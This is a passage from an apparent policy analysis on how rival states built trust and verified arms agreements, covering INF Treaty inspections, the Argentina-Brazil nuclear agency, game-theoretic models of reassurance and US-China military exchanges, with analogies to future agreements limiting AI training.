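The inspectors had 48 hours to look, from the ground, the air or both. They could check whether troops were in the places listed in the notice, but they could not enter military installations or vehicles. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. In 1987 there were only five in Europe, one of them by the United States. The number could stay low because an army preparing an invasion has to gather in one place for weeks, and the government planning it could not know when inspectors would ask to come.

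### Missile inspections under the INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20, the Soviet missile aimed at Western Europe. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. They kept the warheads, because verifying that the warheads had been destroyed would have revealed too much about their design.

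Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and the places where it made, stored or based them. The Soviet list had 130 sites, and the American list had 31 in the United States and Western Europe. The treaty allowed five kinds of inspection to check these lists. The counts below come from the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) and run to June 1994.

| Inspection | What the inspectors did | American inspections | Soviet and Russian inspections |
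|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Counted the missiles and equipment at each listed site | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Watched crews destroy missiles and launchers | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | Confirmed that a site had stopped all banned activity | 100 | 27 |
| Short notice | Went back to listed sites to look for banned missiles | 105 | 105 |
| Factory gate | Watched what left one plant in each country | Up to 30 residents | Up to 30 residents |

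The treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years and 15 a year for the next five. By June 1994, three years after the last missile was gone, each side had used all 105 it was entitled to.

The Americans posted their resident inspectors at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20. The plant was now assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed and that looked much like the SS-20 from outside. The inspectors could not enter the plant, but they patrolled its perimeter and checked vehicles leaving the gate that were large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips leaving a factory without learning how the factory makes them. But a trained model is a file, so it could leave a data centre without passing through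 a gate.

Soviet secrecy and American reluctance both hindered wider inspections. American negotiators first proposed a right to inspect suspect sites that were not on the list. They withdrew the proposal in 1987, when Moscow seemed ready to accept it, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right at American defence plants. American AI companies would probably have similar worries about Chinese inspectors.

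The arms control analyst Krepon (1988) thought people overestimated on-site inspection and that the United States would learn much more from satellites and other intelligence. He had a point, since inspectors who can visit only listed sites will not find a missile hidden elsewhere. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. Moscow had supplied them before signing and had not mentioned them in the talks. But satellites could not show what was inside a closed railway wagon at Votkinsk. Inspections also brought people from the two sides together. One participant told The Moscow Times (2012) that a generation of officers on both sides had "learned to work together and understand each other". Some of the Americans at Votkinsk married Soviet interpreters.

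### A joint measurement of two nuclear explosions

The two governments had observed the 150-kiloton limit since 1976 without ratifying the treaty that contained it. The American negotiator Ifft points out in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that this was awkward. Only after ratification did the treaty require both sides to exchange data on the rock at their test sites and on past tests, which would have made estimates of bomb size more accurate. Without the data, American estimates could put the same Soviet test above or below the limit. Leaked accusations of cheating made it harder to ratify the treaty and so obtain the data needed to resolve them.

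Van der Vink and Paine argue that some of this confusion was deliberate, and that American opponents of a test ban exaggerated the weaknesses of seismic monitoring to keep testing. The United States wanted to use its own method, CORRTEX, which needed a cable in a hole within about 15 yards of the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. That close to the explosion, the wave's speed depends on the bomb's power, so the yield can be calculated from how fast the cable shortens. The Soviet Union preferred to measure the yield from a distance with seismometers.

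In December 1987 they agreed to try both. Under the Joint Verification Experiment, each side would explode a bomb of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own test site while the other measured it. Soviet scientists measured the American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured the Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. A Soviet flag flew inside the Nevada site, two years after the US government had refused to let Soviet seismologists visit a hillside outside it without conditions.

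Both sides were satisfied with the results and wrote new rules that required advance notice of every test and allowed close-in measurement of explosions above 50 kilotons. Each side could also use three seismic stations on the other's territory. The treaty came into force in December 1990, sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. Soviet inspectors then monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. The Americans never monitored another Soviet test, because Gorbachev halted Soviet testing again in 1991.

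Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to meet American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. In October 1991, when Mikhailov was deputy minister of atomic energy, the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to him at a workshop in Washington that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Russia eventually diluted and sold 500 tons of uranium from about 20,000 warheads, and for two decades the fuel supplied about half the needs of American nuclear power stations.

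### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Neither Argentina nor Brazil had nuclear weapons, but in the 1970s and early 1980s each suspected that the other might build one. Both had military governments and were developing ways to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for bombs. Neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In 1980 the military presidents of Argentina and Brazil signed a first agreement on nuclear cooperation, and their technical experts began to meet, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*. Argentina elected Raúl Alfonsín in 1983, Brazil returned to civilian rule under José Sarney in 1985, and the two presidents declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, an enrichment plant that Argentina had built in secret. The following April, Sarney took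 Alfonsín to the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Aramar. The visits showed both countries' nuclear officials and military officers that their own president was willing to open the most sensitive sites to the neighbour, although a president on a tour cannot tell how highly a plant enriches its uranium.

Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, turned the visits into a system of inspections. In September 1990 Collor publicly closed a deep shaft that the Brazilian military had dug for a nuclear test. That November the two presidents agreed to set up mutual inspections. The two countries exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities and materials in January 1991 and began trial inspections before they had a treaty, according to a participant's account in the Institute for Science and International Security's *ABACC*. In July 1991 they signed the treaty, which created the Brazilian-Argentine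 Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Before an inspection, the country being inspected reports how much nuclear material each plant holds and where material has moved. ABACC briefs the inspectors on the plant and gives them instruments and metal seals. At the plant, they compare the records with the material while the operator is present. They write a report and enter their findings in a shared database. ABACC can order a special inspection if there is a serious discrepancy. According to IPS, Brazilian experts made 58 visits to Argentine sites in 2009, and Argentine inspectors made 60 to Brazilian ones.

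A Brazilian inspector has little reason to overlook missing Argentine uranium. But the two governments could agree to hide something from everyone else, so a second agreement, signed in December 1991, brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects alongside ABACC and reaches its own conclusions. Brazil and the IAEA still disagreed in 2004, when Brazil put screens around its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to keep IAEA inspectors from seeing the design. They settled on a way to check the uranium without a full view of the machines.

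The same rule for AI would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres and American inspectors in Chinese ones. Argentina and Brazil could accept the rule partly because they were at roughly the same technical level, so neither had much more to lose than the other from what an inspector might learn.

### Why governments accepted inspectors

The change of leader best explains the timing on the Soviet side. Gorbachev stopped testing five months after taking office, and his government accepted inspectors on Soviet soil within eighteen months. The Soviet economy had already been stagnating for years under leaders who refused such inspections. Economic trouble gave him a reason to cut military spending, and inspections were one of the American conditions for matching cuts, but this does not explain the seismic stations, which saved no money. Democracy does not explain the change either, since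 the first contested Soviet elections came in March 1989, after the INF Treaty and the joint experiment.

Gorbachev also made much larger concessions than letting in inspectors. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on intermediate-range missiles include limits on Reagan's planned missile defence. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and that autumn he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Kydd later interpreted such concessions as costly signals, while other theorists put more weight on the risks Gorbachev ran at home.

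Reagan was president both when his officials restricted the Soviet seismologists in 1986 and when Soviet scientists came to Nevada in 1988, so a new leader cannot explain the change in Washington. The steps themselves probably mattered more there. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the talks on test verification changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance. Politics also helped, since Reagan faced pressure from Congress and from a mass movement against nuclear weapons, and wanted a success after the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. Maynard Glitman, his chief negotiator on the INF Treaty, told the Senate that better relations "cannot be based solely on arms control" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

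Argentina and Brazil reached their first agreement without democracy, but their presidents opened the secret plants only after it returned. Both countries also had heavy foreign debts and little money for a nuclear race. Nuclear Engineering International gives some of the credit to the technical experts, who designed the inspections during years of regular meetings and had a working plan ready when Menem and Collor wanted one. Soviet and American experts had done the same for Gorbachev, who could approve the seismic stations in less than a week because the experts had already worked out where to put them.

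### Where the arrangements broke down

Under the Stockholm rules, a state did not have to give 42 days' notice of an exercise if its own troops had no warning of it. European governments kept this exception when they replaced the Stockholm Document with the Vienna Document in 1990. In February 2014 Russia ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops while its forces were taking over Crimea. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia about the troops gathering near its border, and Russia did not answer. Russia invaded later that month.

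The INF Treaty's inspections ended on 1 June 2001, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, but its missile ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and countered that American launchers in Romania, built to fire missile interceptors, could also hold banned cruise missiles. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in November 2016 and December 2017, but the first meeting made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

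An article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed resolving the dispute through mutual inspections like those of 1988. American officials would open some of the launchers in Romania to Russian experts, and Russia would hold a similar exhibit to show that its missile was legal. Russia displayed the missile's launch tube in January 2019, but the United States did not attend, saying that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at its container. Inspections of the old kind might not have settled the matter either, since they covered only listed sites and the missile was new.

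The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles first, but in August 2025 it announced that it no longer felt bound by that promise.

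## Models and experiments since 2000 on how states come to trust each other

Osgood's method calls for a first step that is safe but still large enough to convince a suspicious rival, and such a step may not exist. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this problem in a 2000 article and a 2005 book, using a model in which two states deal with each other twice.

### How large a first step should be

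In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) present Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Each state either cooperates or refuses, without knowing what the other will do.

| Outcome for a state | Security-seeking state gets | Exploitative state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats a cooperating partner | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and its partner cheats | −1 | −1 |

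Suppose first that the two states meet only once. An exploitative state never cooperates, because it does better by cheating whatever its partner does. A security-seeking state can therefore expect cooperation only from another security-seeking state. Its level of trust, t, is the probability it assigns to facing one. If it cooperates, it gets 2 with probability t and −1 otherwise, for an average of 3t − 1. If it refuses, it averages t. Cooperating is at least as good when 3t − 1 ≥ t, which means t must be at least 1/2.

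Countries A and B, each about to start a dangerous training run, might trust each other much less than that. Kydd lets them begin with a smaller step, such as each opening one data centre to inspectors. The payoffs in this first round are the ones in the table multiplied by a, so a = 0.5 means the first step matters half as much as the main bargain. Before the second round, each side sees what the other did in the first.

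The first round reveals intentions if security-seeking states cooperate in it and exploitative states refuse. Suppose both governments expect this. A security-seeking state that cooperates averages a(3t − 1) in the first round. With probability t its partner cooperates too, and the two then trust each other enough to cooperate on the main bargain, which pays 2. If it refuses, it averages at in the first round and gets nothing in the second, because its partner now takes it for exploitative. So it cooperates if

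a(3t − 1) + 2t ≥ at, which simplifies to a ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

An exploitative state that refuses averages 2at in the first round and nothing afterwards. It could instead pretend to be security-seeking. That would bring it only a(2t − 1) on average in the first round, but it could then cheat a partner that trusted it, which is worth 2t. It refuses if

2at ≥ a(2t − 1) + 2t, which simplifies to a ≥ 2t.

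For t below 1/2, then, a first step reveals intentions when its size lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t).

| Trust (t) | Smallest step that reveals intentions | Largest step a security-seeking state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

When t = 0.2 and the first step is worth 0.3 of the main bargain, an exploitative state averages 0.22 by pretending to be cooperative and 0.12 by refusing, so cooperation is little evidence that a state seeks only security. If the first step is worth as much as the main bargain, a security-seeking state averages 0 by cooperating and 0.20 by refusing, so it refuses too. If the first step is worth 0.5 of the main bargain, a security-seeking state does better by cooperating and an exploitative state does better by refusing, so their choices reveal which kind they are.

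The range never shrinks to zero. Both kinds of state lose the same amount when a partner cheats them, but only an exploitative state gives up something it wants by not cheating, so it is always less willing to cooperate. Kydd concluded that security-seeking states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

But the range of workable steps narrows quickly as trust falls. When trust drops from 0.2 to 0.1, the gap between the smallest and largest workable steps shrinks from 0.27 to 0.05. A hotline would be too small a step for any of these ranges. The two governments also have to agree on how much a step is worth. When trust is 0.1, the largest workable step is only a quarter bigger than the smallest, and nobody can value an inspection or a missile cut that precisely. American officials misjudged four of the nine Soviet attempts at reassurance that Bowen studied.

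### The case that intentions cannot be known

Offensive realists, among them John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, think it is hopeless to search for concessions that would prove a state's good faith. They argue that states have to compete for power because no higher authority will protect them. No government can know another's plans, and one that guesses wrong may not survive, so it has to prepare for the worst even if the worst is unlikely. A concession large enough to prove good faith is therefore too dangerous for a nervous state to make, while a safe one proves nothing because an exploitative state could make it too and wait for a better moment to attack.

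Kydd's model answers part of this by showing that there is always some step that is neither useless nor reckless, provided the rival really is security-seeking. Assuming the worst also lowers a state's expected payoff. A state that puts trust at 0.6 averages 0.8 by cooperating once and 0.6 by refusing, so it loses a quarter of its expected payoff if it acts as though trust were zero. It may also frighten a rival that meant no harm. Yoder and Haynes even call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states.

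That seems too harsh, because the result depends on how much a state loses when its partner cheats. Suppose the loss is 20 instead of 1, perhaps because cheating would give the partner a permanent military advantage. A state that meets its rival only once then needs trust of about 0.95 before it cooperates. With two rounds and trust of 0.2, a first step reveals intentions only if it is worth between 2.47% and 2.53% of the main bargain. A negotiator could find a step in that range only by luck. Offensive realists are wrong that reassurance is impossible in principle, but their argument is strong in practice when betrayal would be ruinous. Some governments may come to believe that betrayal over advanced AI would be.

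### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes also tested whether people behave as Kydd's model predicts. They recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates, for 18 sessions at Purdue University and collected 8,046 observations. A computer paired the players at random and gave each the incentives of either a security-seeking or an exploitative state. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was security-seeking, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

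Players each earned between nothing and $1 in the second round, and the same amounts multiplied by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 in the first. Between the rounds, they saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent reward and said how confident they were. Players repeated the game between 24 and 43 times in each session, with new pairings.

As Kydd predicted, cooperation in the first round was a better sign that a player was security-seeking when that round's stakes were higher. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in it were security-seeking, barely above the roughly even odds at the start. When it was worth twice as much as the second, nearly 85% were. Players noticed the difference and trusted a partner more after cooperation at higher stakes. But security-seeking players were much less willing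 to cooperate when the first round was worth that much, so pairs of them did best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts.

Pairs of security-seeking players, however, cooperated much less often than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, it predicts that such pairs will always end up cooperating. Averaged over all levels of trust, their highest cooperation rate was just over 40%, when the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second. With high initial trust, the highest rate was 54%, when the two rounds were worth the same. With low initial trust, between 60% and 80% of these pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. Kydd had argued that low initial trust need not prevent reassurance, but it made reassurance harder in the laboratory.

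Part of the reason was excessive pessimism. Security-seeking players refused to cooperate in the first round 43% of the time when cooperating was the better choice given how other players actually behaved. With high trust and a first round worth 0.6, players earned $0.91 on average by cooperating and $0.65 by refusing. Those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who cooperated, and they raised their trust less when a partner cooperated. Dislike of risk may explain some of the refusals, but it doesn't explain the less accurate guesses. Players behaved much the same late in a session as at the start, so practice didn't help.

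The players were students playing for a dollar, and Yoder and Haynes accept that policy-makers may reason more carefully. But the experiment also removed most of what makes reassurance hard. Players knew the exact odds and stakes, and nobody could misread a partner's move. If people are too suspicious even then, governments with worse information probably will be too. However, governments can also talk, send inspectors and deal with the same rival for decades, none of which the players could do, so the 54% does not predict how often rival states will succeed. The finding most likely to carry over is that some people assume the worst while others in the same position do not, so a change of leader can make an agreement possible when nothing else has changed.

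### Starting with domestic policy

Roseanne McManus, a political scientist at Penn State, and her coauthors argue in "The Domestic Sources of International Trust", a 2026 article in the *American Political Science Review*, that a government may be able to start building trust at home if trust is too low for any concession abroad. Domestic choices can help show a state's aims abroad without letting a rival exploit it, as Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* explains.

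A government that scraps missiles is worse off if its rival keeps its own, but how much it gains or loses by freeing political prisoners depends little on what its rival does. McManus and her coauthors measure how independent a policy's payoff is of the rival's choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their main example, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to a security-seeking state, mutual refusal 0, being cheated −0.9 and cheating a cooperating partner −0.1. Let b be the independence of a domestic reform, and suppose the state is certain that its rival will try to take advantage. Reforming is then worth b − 0.9(1 − b) and not reforming is worth −0.1b, so even a state with no trust in its rival does better to reform if b is above 0.45. Above that level there is also no upper limit on the size of the first step, so the state doesn't have to find a step of exactly the right size.

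In the model of ordinary foreign concessions by McManus and her coauthors, nobody takes the first step if trust is below a minimum level. Kydd found no minimum because his model lets the first step shrink as trust falls, while theirs begins with two rounds of equal importance. Kydd's model also has a minimum if the rounds are equal (a = 1), since the condition a ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t) then holds only if t is at least 1/4. Whether distrustful rivals can start with foreign policy therefore depends on whether they can find a concession that is small enough but still meaningful.

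A domestic choice is a useful signal only if it helps other states judge a government's aims abroad, and liberal reforms don't always do this. After Park Chung-hee led a military coup in South Korea in 1961, American intelligence could not rule out that he was a communist agent. Washington held back its support while Park suppressed communists at home and began an authoritarian programme of economic reform. The crackdown was reassuring because a communist agent would have been unlikely to carry it out, and by the end of the year Kennedy had received Park at the White House.

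McManus and her coauthors also argue that Gorbachev's release of dissidents and his loosening of censorship won American trust before the INF Treaty did. The order of events only partly supports them, because Gorbachev had halted nuclear tests more than a year before he let the physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile. He was evidently willing to take a risk abroad while trust was still very low. But the test halt did not persuade Reagan, so the domestic reforms may have done more to win trust in Washington. A government that put strict safety rules on its own AI companies could hope for a similar effect, though a rival might suspect that the rules were meant to control what citizens read.

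### When inspection reveals too much

Perfect inspection would make building trust mostly unnecessary. If a state could see at once that its rival was cheating, it could respond at once, and the rival's intentions would matter much less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, conclude that governments seldom arrange such inspection because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also show an enemy where to attack. Khrushchev made the same point to the American diplomat Averell Harriman, who had assured him that inspectors would not spy. "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese," he said, as quoted by Fearon (1998) in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*.

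In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly arm and the other wants to be sure that it doesn't. The inspecting state needs a good enough chance of catching a violation to make cheating unprofitable. The inspected state needs to keep enough hidden that its rival would not do better by attacking or starting an arms race. If deterring cheating requires a 70% chance of detection, for example, but any access that gives more than a 50% chance would reveal too much, no deal is possible, even if neither side wants to cheat. If inspections revealed nothing beyond compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspections therefore reduce how much the inspecting state has to trust its rival, but they require the inspected state to trust the inspecting state more.

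Iraq is their most striking case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also where Saddam lived. They also wanted to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The United States was then trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Saddam did intend to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so the suspicion had some basis. But recordings of his meetings show him and his officials discussing whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime.

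Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check the limits without inspectors. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and nobody could be sure what it would make next without going inside. Britain refused to allow such inspections. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the navy minister feared that inspectors would discover "the bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing that Britain could help defend it against Germany.

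After the Americans gave up their demand to inspect anywhere at any time, the negotiators of the INF Treaty solved this problem with a sensor at the factory gate. It could detect whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state has complied, or better satellites and other ways of watching from outside. They expect open societies to find agreement easier because such societies have fewer secrets an inspector could discover.

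AI looks like a hard case by these standards. Coe and Vaynman expect limits on warships to be easier to check than limits on cyber weapons, because a warship is large and clearly military. A data centre is large too, but its chips can train a dangerous model or run a bank's software, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference might learn a company's or an army's secrets.

Arms control agreements are rare, but Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that rivals are more likely to accept close inspection when political upheaval in one of them makes the other less sure what to expect. A government that puts the chance that its enemy will cheat at 90% sees no point in negotiating. If a new leader or a scandal lowers that estimate to 50%, a deal may be worth trying, but only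 with strict checks. In September 1987, three months before the signing of the INF Treaty, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

Vaynman and McManus therefore explain Gorbachev's effect on Washington differently. McManus and her coauthors think his reforms showed American officials what he wanted. In Vaynman's account, it could have been enough for change in Moscow to make them doubt what they thought they knew. Either effect would raise t from a very low level, which in Kydd's model widens the range of first steps that can work.

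### Why a lasting bargain is hard to strike

Even rivals that trust each other and can check compliance have to agree on terms. Limiting each country's AI training to its present level would preserve the American lead, while an equal limit would remove it. The United States and China might each prefer either limit to no limit and still spend years arguing about which to adopt.

Fearon's article, written shortly before Kydd's, shows how this problem interacts with the danger of cheating. Scholars had long argued that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other far into the future, because a state that cheats would lose many years of benefits. Fearon agrees that this expectation makes a bargain easier to enforce, but argues that it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will last longer.

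In Fearon's model, two states choose between two possible deals, each of which favours one of them. They wait until one gives in. On a scale where the benefits to be shared are worth 1 a year, let d be the difference between the better deal and the worse one. Let c₁ and c₂ be what each state loses every year without an agreement, and let r be the rate at which they discount the future. Unless one side concedes at once, the average delay is

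d / (r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)).

Fearon gives an example in which d is 1, each side loses 5 a year without a deal and both discount the future by 10% a year. The average delay is then one year, with a 63% chance of agreement in the first year. If they discount by only 5%, because they care more about the future, the average delay rises to two years and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to 39%. If they still discount by 10% but each loses only 1 a year, the average delay is five years. A danger that hurts both sides now should therefore bring agreement sooner than one they expect to face later.

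Fearon thinks this describes the early arms race better than fear of cheating does. Verification was poor in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union refused inspections. But in June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet bloc "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He was willing to pay for an arms race because he expected Moscow to give in first. He also thought that the greater military potential of the United States gave it bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return.

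The theory is less certain than the formula suggests. Real negotiators can usually compromise, and Fearon acknowledges that in models that allow compromise offers, it is unclear whether a longer future causes more delay. It is also hard to measure how much leaders care about the future, so he compares kinds of agreement as a rough test. Border disputes, whose settlement both sides expect to be permanent, often last for decades, while central banks quickly agree to support a currency for a few weeks. That fits his argument, although borders may also be harder to settle because people care more about them.

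Long arguments over the details of an agreement are therefore mildly encouraging, because they suggest that the negotiators expect to be held to the result. States that expect a rival to break any agreement have no reason to fight over its wording, and may make proposals only for publicity, as both Dulles and the Soviet side were suspected of doing.

A deadline that nobody can move can shorten negotiations. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the main concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress to make a deal expired. Negotiations in the later Uruguay Round collapsed in December 1990. Congress extended the American negotiators' authority in May 1991, and the new deadline of June 1993 also passed without an agreement.

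## 1995 to 2023: how agreements between the United States and China held up

From the mid-1990s, the United States and China relied on small arrangements, such as visits between scientists, yearly meetings of officers, hotlines, voluntary rules for ships and aircraft, and a promise about hacking. They never negotiated anything like the INF Treaty. Most of the arrangements were still formally in place in 2023, but several had failed during crises, when they would have been useful.

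### Exchanges between nuclear weapons laboratories

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, an official at the US State Department, asked the Department of Energy to bring scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories together with their Chinese counterparts. According to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), the two sides promised to develop arms control technology together, look for ways to build trust by sharing information about nuclear facilities, and form lasting professional ties. Neither side paid the other. No government officials took part, but both governments supervised the work closely.

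The main project was a demonstration near Beijing in 1998 of how to guard nuclear material and keep count of it. The Chinese provided a vault, the material and instruments to measure it, and the Americans provided sensors, alarms and software. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists had travelled 28 hours to a workshop the previous August, where American scientists explained how they help their government decide which nuclear exports to restrict.

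The Chinese institutes also turned down some proposals. In 1996 the Americans suggested recording mining explosions in both countries to make them easier to tell from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined, partly because the recordings might help someone work out how powerful past tests had been. This was a reasonable worry. According to the American Foreign Service Association, what American laboratory visitors learned about the rock and tunnels at the Lop Nur test site later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. Even the word "transparency" caused trouble. An American participant recalled in the Pulitzer Center's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017) that it reminded the Chinese scientists of the Cultural Revolution, when the authorities had made people write confessions and inform on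 their families.

In May 1999 a committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing the designs of American hydrogen bombs. It also accused Chinese scientists of using the arms control exchanges to gather intelligence. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, replied that the laboratories had recognised this risk from the beginning and had procedures to control it that the committee did not discuss. Four experts at Stanford found no evidence that Chinese visitors had abused their access. In the best-known prosecution, the government held Wen Ho Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos, in solitary confinement for nine months on 59 charges, then dropped all but one, to which he pleaded guilty.

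The Chinese side suspended the exchanges. Many of its scientists felt insulted, and the director of the Chinese weapons laboratory wanted an apology, which Washington had still not given in 2017. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) found that resuming the exchanges was still sensitive after fifteen years.

Civilian nuclear cooperation survived on a smaller scale. The work that lasted addressed dangers from third parties and avoided either country's own weapons. American and Chinese experts worked together to protect the 2008 Beijing Olympics from radioactive attack. They also spent a decade planning the conversion of a Chinese-built research reactor in Ghana to fuel that could not be used directly in a bomb, and the old fuel was flown back to Beijing in August 2017. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and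 Hecker, 2023) describes unofficial workshops from 2014 to 2020 that included people from the Chinese weapons laboratory. The organisers chose topics such as nuclear terrorism and North Korea, and concentrated on defining threats instead of exchanging technology.

### Yearly talks on safety at sea

The United States offered China a draft agreement on maritime and air safety in December 1996, according to Thayer (2012). In January 1998 the U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It commits the two militaries only to talk and contains no rules for ships or aircraft, unlike the US-Soviet agreement of 1972, which prohibited certain actions by captains.

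The United States and China promised to meet once a year for two or three days, taking turns as host, with an admiral or general leading each delegation. Working groups of experts would report to the annual meeting. The two sides could also hold special meetings if both agreed. They would keep their discussions private and release only an agreed summary. Either side could end the agreement with three months' notice.

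The agreement did not settle a basic dispute over American ships and aircraft gathering intelligence in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States says international law allows this, and China objects. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* presents the agreement as a forum for working on that disagreement, but more than two decades of meetings have not resolved it.

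On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Michael Green, then a White House adviser, recalls in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Chinese leader Jiang Zemin, without success. Green says that the arrangements of the late 1990s were supposed to let the American commander in the Pacific reach his Chinese equivalent quickly, but that they didn't work. The 1998 agreement did not require anyone to take a call.

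The meetings continued anyway, though The Diplomat's *US and China Conclude Annual Military Safety Talks in Hawaii* (2017) noted that unsafe encounters had continued too. Both sides must agree on the agenda, so either can block a meeting by withholding its agreement. The session planned for late 2020 failed. According to Ng's *US and China maritime defence talks to resume*, the Americans said the Chinese had not turned up, while the Chinese said the Americans had tried to force the agenda. The two sides met by video a year later. After a longer break from 2022 to 2024, the talks resumed, and officers met again in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026, as CGTN (2026) reported.

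In 28 years, neither government has used its right to leave the agreement with three months' notice. The agreement has probably lasted because it requires little of either government and gives each military a place to raise complaints. For the same reasons, its survival is weak evidence that the two countries trust each other.

### The defence telephone link

Bill Clinton and Jiang agreed in 1997 to set up a hotline between the two leaders. Two years later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. Washington said the bombing was a mistake, but the Chinese leadership did not answer Clinton's call (Stokes and Cooper, 2020, *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*).

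In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up their own line, the Defense Telephone Link. They used it only four times up to 2014, and China twice cut it for long periods to protest against American actions. But after one set of American naval operations in the South China Sea, the Chinese military used the link to request a conversation with the head of the US Navy.

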